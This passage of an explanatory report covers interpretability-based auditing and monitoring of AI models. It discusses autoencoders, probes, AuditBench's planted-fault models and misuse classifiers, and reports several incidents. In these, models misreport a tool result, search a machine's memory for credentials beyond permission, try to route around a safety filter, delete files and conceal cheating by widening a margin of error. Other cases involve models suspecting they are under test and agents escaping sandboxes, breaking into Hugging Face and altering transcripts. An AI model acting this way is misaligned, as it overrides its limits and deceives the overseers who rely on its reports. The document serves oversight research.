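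Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. This limits what we can infer about features, because they may have worked as an indirect way of searching the training data. A company investigating an unknown fault wouldn't know which documents to include.

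### How natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, were an attempt to do without the incriminating data. Training one takes these steps:

1. Choose a layer of the model under study and record its activations while it reads a large amount of text.
2. Make two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the chosen one, reads the description and produces an activation.
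3. Give both copies a head start. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
4. Let the verbaliser describe new activations. The closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation, the higher the verbaliser's reward. A penalty discourages it from drifting away from readable language.
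5. At the same time, adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error, then repeat the last two steps many times.

The measure of success is

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score rose from 0.3 to 0.4 after the head start to 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

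The descriptions stayed readable only when the verbaliser had the head start; otherwise it wrote nonsense. Paraphrasing the readable descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so the two copies were not using a private code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but gave it background instructions containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then edited a description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. The result is fragile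 because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't recur in the public version of the model.

### False details and the audit

When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit, the description quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. On ordinary passages, where a grader could compare each claim with the source, claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about particular names or quotations. False claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes and then sought confirmation by other methods. More training did not make false claims rarer.

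This is awkward for someone approving code. A statement like "This passage is about security exceptions" tends to be right, but the reviewer could see that from the file. "The model knows that revoked users can still log in" would be far more useful, but specific claims like this most need checking. The grader could test claims about a text by reading it, but there is no equivalent way to test claims about what a model was thinking.

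For the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the invented study. An AI agent could talk to the model, read descriptions of its activations, or both. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited biases in reward models, not just list the habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the descriptions succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time and agents without them less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying idea.

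An improvement from 3 to about 13 per cent is large, although the agent still failed about six times in seven. Two other results make the improvement less informative about unknown faults. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, so they helped mainly with finding the common cause. The results also depended heavily on which layer was read. The researchers chose a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. At a layer two-thirds of the way up, the descriptions named individual biases but not the general idea. An auditor who knew nothing about the fault would have had to guess the layer.

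When agents could search the original documents, they often found the invented study almost at once by looking for "reward model", and the descriptions added nothing.

### Fifty-six models with planted habits

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, because testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour using either sample conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method had the model imitate replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

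An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished by submitting ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Five tools read or altered activations: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On average they changed the success rate as follows:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of the internal tools |
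|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | down 3.8 points |

Reading the model's internals helped most where the fault was already easiest to find. The best tools didn't use activations. One had a second model write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, which raised the overall success rate to 58.0 per cent. Among the internal tools, activation oracles and one form of steering did best, while steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

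Even a correct signal didn't always help the agents. In one planted behaviour, close to what a code reviewer worries about, the model is given a programming problem with no solution, writes code that returns the answers the tests expect, and presents it as finished work. The sparse autoencoder displayed a fair clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. On another model, quietly hostile to AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and a tool that only used prompts raised it to 15.

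The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that such narrow training can leave unusually clear traces, so a fault that emerged gradually in ordinary training might be harder to find. Auditing also differs from reviewing a code change before approval, because the auditor can question a whole model and already knows that something is wrong with it, while the reviewer sees only one change, which is probably fine.

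Every one of AuditBench's 56 models has a planted fault, so a success rate on it also does not measure false alarms on models without one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models when they tested Anthropic's procedure for auditing models before release. A person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage, which made them easier to catch. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, because a procedure that wrongly flagged a third of all harmless models would still clear both 44 per cent of the time.

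## Internal checks in released systems and incident investigations

In the tests with planted faults, the researchers knew what was wrong with each model, but a company about to release a new model doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it, and often its only evidence is some odd behaviour. Anthropic reads activations to investigate such behaviour and reports the results in its system cards, which describe each model's abilities and safety tests. Google and Anthropic also read activations in released products, mainly to stop misuse.

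### A misreported tool result

The 491 case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 491 although its tool had returned 492, came from one of these assessments. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, automated tests had shown that when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model tended to claim that the tool had returned the expected one. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model meant to mislead the user.

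The attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause, which was that the model had already worked out an answer. But features for deception and mistakes became active after the model wrote 491. A second model, trained to describe activations in words, wrote that the assistant was "attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer". When the researchers had Claude write the user's next message, its replies included "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model did not set out to deceive anyone but recognised afterwards that its report was misleading.

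The third piece of evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of activations. The case also shows that timing matters for an internal check. A check that read the whole reply would have flagged deception, and the reviewer would probably have misunderstood why the model gave that answer.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka", and the model replied in Russian. A feature for Russia was active on the word "next", before the prompt mentioned vodka. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions of the activations mentioned the language long before the model switched to it. These readings show when the model guessed the user's language, but not which circuit produced the guess.

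### Searching training runs for warning signs

Anthropic scanned transcripts from the later stages of training Claude Mythos Preview, which a limited group of customers received in April 2026, on a larger scale than it had before. The researchers chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. They found each feature's highest activation in each sampled transcript, and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand.

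This is close to the listed-features design for a gate, except that nobody had to make a decision while the model waited. The sorting matters a great deal because each feature is designed to flag about one in a hundred ordinary transcripts. If there were 50 features, a number invented for illustration, and they activated independently, about 40 per cent of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag.

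One flagged transcript involved a code change that required deleting files. A bug had removed the model's deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. While it considered doing this, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so the outcome alone would have given no reason to look at this transcript. In another transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that might show how its work would be graded. It eventually found such files.

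Anthropic presents these as case studies rather than error rates, so they don't show how much the scan missed. The company fixed some of the training problems it found this way but never used the activations to reward or penalise the model.

The researchers had less success explaining how training had changed the model. The effect of individual features often shifted during training, so they struggled to link a change in behaviour to any particular feature. A simple text search of the training data for commands used in the bad behaviour sometimes worked better.

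### What an active feature means

Mythos Preview sometimes ignored reasonable limits to finish a task, especially in earlier versions. In one coding session, a user asked it to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model had no signing credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the machine, including the memory of another running program, for credentials. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active throughout. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model represented its actions as risky, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

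The researchers then changed the strength of the feature for unsafe and risky code. Weakening it stopped most of the searching because the model no longer considered the idea and did the task in ordinary ways. Strengthening it had the same effect because the model recognised the danger and refused to continue. In some other cases, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely and a larger one made it less likely. A high reading can therefore precede either a harmful action or a refusal, so a gate with a simple threshold would hold both.

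A second session resembles the login example with its "bypassing authentication" flag. A safety filter had stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned to have the user add the same setting later. The filter blocked this second attempt too. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. Yet the descriptions of the activations suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. The features correctly indicated that the model was getting around a check, but not whether it thought this was wrong.

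Activity linked to positive emotions can be a warning sign, though probably not one that anyone would think to monitor. The researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked. They cut each session off just before that action and let the model continue while they strengthened various directions in its activations. Directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and do more damage. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Even without any intervention, positive emotions were on average more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think.

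In two transcripts, the model also tried to cover up what it had done. In one, it was instructed not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote too broad a search, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which supports the view that this was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion, a motive confirmed by its written reasoning, where it wanted the range to look "tight but not implausibly tight". The activations mainly added evidence about when the accident turned into cheating.

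All of these sessions came from earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic has not seen such cover-ups in the final one.

### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

A model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in real use. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an early attempt to measure this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. The model took no harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to elicit one, but in more than 80 per cent of them its output included a suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from directions that seemed to represent being in a test. It mentioned tests less often, and with some of these directions it took the harmful action in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios. Steering with random directions had neither effect. The rate of harmful action in the model's predecessor was about 11 per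 cent, higher than in the steered model.

Apollo Research, an outside group, began to examine Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment because the model mentioned tests so often. Anthropic repeated the steering experiment with four test-related directions. It made one by subtracting the activations for a prompt about an ordinary conversation from those for a prompt about an AI being tested. Suppressing this direction moderately increased bad behaviour, mostly helping with misuse and obeying harmful instructions. The other three directions had much smaller effects. In scenarios about blackmail, framing someone for a crime and sabotaging research, harmful actions stayed near zero throughout.

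The increase has two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may behave worse when it believes a situation is real. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse. If so, it would also check in real use, and the tests would be fairly accurate. The steering experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In a related experiment, suppressing test awareness did not change the model's scores on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign that it had been holding back on them.

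The model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each reply in the blackmail scenario, generated a verbal description of the activations at each token, and counted the reply as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. The rate was very high, but this criterion is lenient. If descriptions wrongly mentioned a test for just 2 per cent of tokens, independently, 64 per cent of replies would count as showing awareness from these errors alone. Steering lowered the rate, but that is weak confirmation because steering directly changes the activations being described.

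The measurement for Mythos Preview is more convincing because it has a control. The researchers produced a text description of the model's activation just before each reply. In automated tests of its behaviour, 83.0 per cent of replies showed no awareness of a test, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous and 7.6 per cent showed awareness, mostly unspoken. For example, when a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium, the model's written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, while the description included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In real coding sessions, which served as the control, only seven of about 2,700 replies showed any sign of awareness. However, a separate probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

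For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a stricter definition. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked test awareness to a specific choice the model made. These are the shares of transcripts with such scores, as quoted by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

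| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43 per cent can't be compared with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, because one counts whole transcripts and the other single replies. As cheema points out, the new system card gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because a judge reading a transcript can't tell what the model would have done if it had not been aware of a test.

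### How much the readings affected release

Anthropic saw more misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6 than in its predecessor in a few areas, such as taking risky actions without permission. The company says none of this was serious enough to affect its decision to release the model.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses the readings from Mythos Preview as part of a wider assessment of the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". One concern was that the model might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Suppressing its test awareness moderately increased bad behaviour, but not the kinds most relevant to these risks. Anthropic treats this as some evidence against the concern, but relies mainly on the model's record in real work inside the company.

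The same document describes a test of the assessment, in which Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only in particular circumstances. The pre-release audit missed it, but the company's monitoring of models in use detected it. Audits had succeeded in all earlier exercises of this kind, but this failure shows that a clean assessment can't replace checks on individual changes.

Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available in November despite the model's test awareness. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users can access Fable 5.2, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

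### Live screening for misuse

Probes already read the activations of models that people use every day. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, published in January 2026, describes a system for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. A probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange, and the system passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier instead of refusing them outright.

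The first stage can be fairly inaccurate because the exchanges it flags get a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that the first stage can flag a larger share of exchanges without causing many refusals, so a weaker model that uses less compute is good enough. The second stage combines a probe with a separate model that reads the text. The two together do better than either alone, probably because they make somewhat different mistakes.

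Two-stage screening and other improvements cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the classifier Anthropic started from. Adding probes cut it by a further factor of about seven, for a total reduction of 40 times. The whole system adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. It flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for the previous generation.

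It is harder to say how many attacks get through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no single attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Some attacks may still have worked on some of the questions, so this result can't be converted into a miss rate.

If a gate for code changes wrongly held only 0.05 per cent of harmless changes, rather than the 1 per cent assumed in the earlier example, it would hold about 50 harmless changes out of 100,000 instead of 1,000. If it still caught nine of the ten harmful ones, about 15 per cent of the changes it held would be harmful, up from 0.9 per cent. But there is little reason to expect a probe for harmful code to be this accurate, because a company has few real examples of an agent knowingly submitting a harmful change, whereas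 it can write any number of forbidden requests to train a probe on.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing probes often fail when real use differs from their training data, a problem that matters for coding agents. The change from short to long inputs was especially difficult, so the Google team designed new kinds of probe to handle it.

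A probe can become less reliable as its input gets longer. Suppose a probe averages its score over all tokens, and a harmful request contains 40 tokens that score 1 while all other tokens score 0. The average is 0.2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but 0.0004 in one of 100,000. Using the highest score avoids this dilution but creates more false alarms. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens will raise an alarm 0.2 per cent of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens 63 per cent of the time. A coding agent may read many files before it makes a change, so a gate would routinely have to handle long inputs.

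Kramár and colleagues also tried pairing probes with prompted classifiers, which are language models given written instructions about what to look for. Google uses probes in Gemini. Like Anthropic's system, they are meant mainly to detect people who want help with something harmful. A probe trained on users' requests may not detect an agent that harms a project without being asked to.

### What approves an agent's actions today

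Anthropic lists the safeguards it used in April 2026 to protect its own systems from Mythos Preview. People review code before it enters shared codebases. A Claude model with written instructions also reviews proposed changes, looking for common errors, obvious security holes, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Automated tests check that new code doesn't break certain security rules, such as those governing which machines may communicate. For the most autonomous uses, Anthropic either confines the agent to a restricted environment or uses classifiers that can block its actions.

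Another Claude model reads records of agents' actions, but only after the agents have acted. Researchers then review about 50 of the resulting cases a week by hand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the same kinds of safeguard.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe checks that can stop an agent's code change, and Anthropic and Google describe live probes that read activations. None of these documents describes a released system that reads an agent's activations to decide whether its next action may go ahead. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies that own the models, since Anthropic's misuse screening adds little cost. The lack of reliable error rates for detecting harmful actions by agents seems a more likely obstacle.

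Anthropic said in April that it hoped to extend its "internal monitoring", which refers to monitoring how models are used inside the company, not monitoring their activations.

### Investigating the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, their evidence consisted of a message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

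Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report doesn't contain them either. Neither report mentions anyone examining the model's activations, though this doesn't prove that nobody did. METR also wrote that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either.

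Nobody can recover a model's activations from saved text without the model itself. Investigators who want to know why an agent acted as it did, not just what it did, would therefore need the company to keep a working copy of the model.

Stopping the attack might not have required activations. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the first signs more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. But the written record was not entirely reliable. METR found that the agents had made small alterations to about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful attempts. Activations could have provided a second source of evidence about what the agents were doing. Models might, however, learn to hide from internal checks too, and Henry, who develops probes, has not yet shown that probes work on agents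 that know about them.

Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incident disclosures. The earlier rating was based partly on readings of activations, and it changed only after misbehaviour outside the planned tests.
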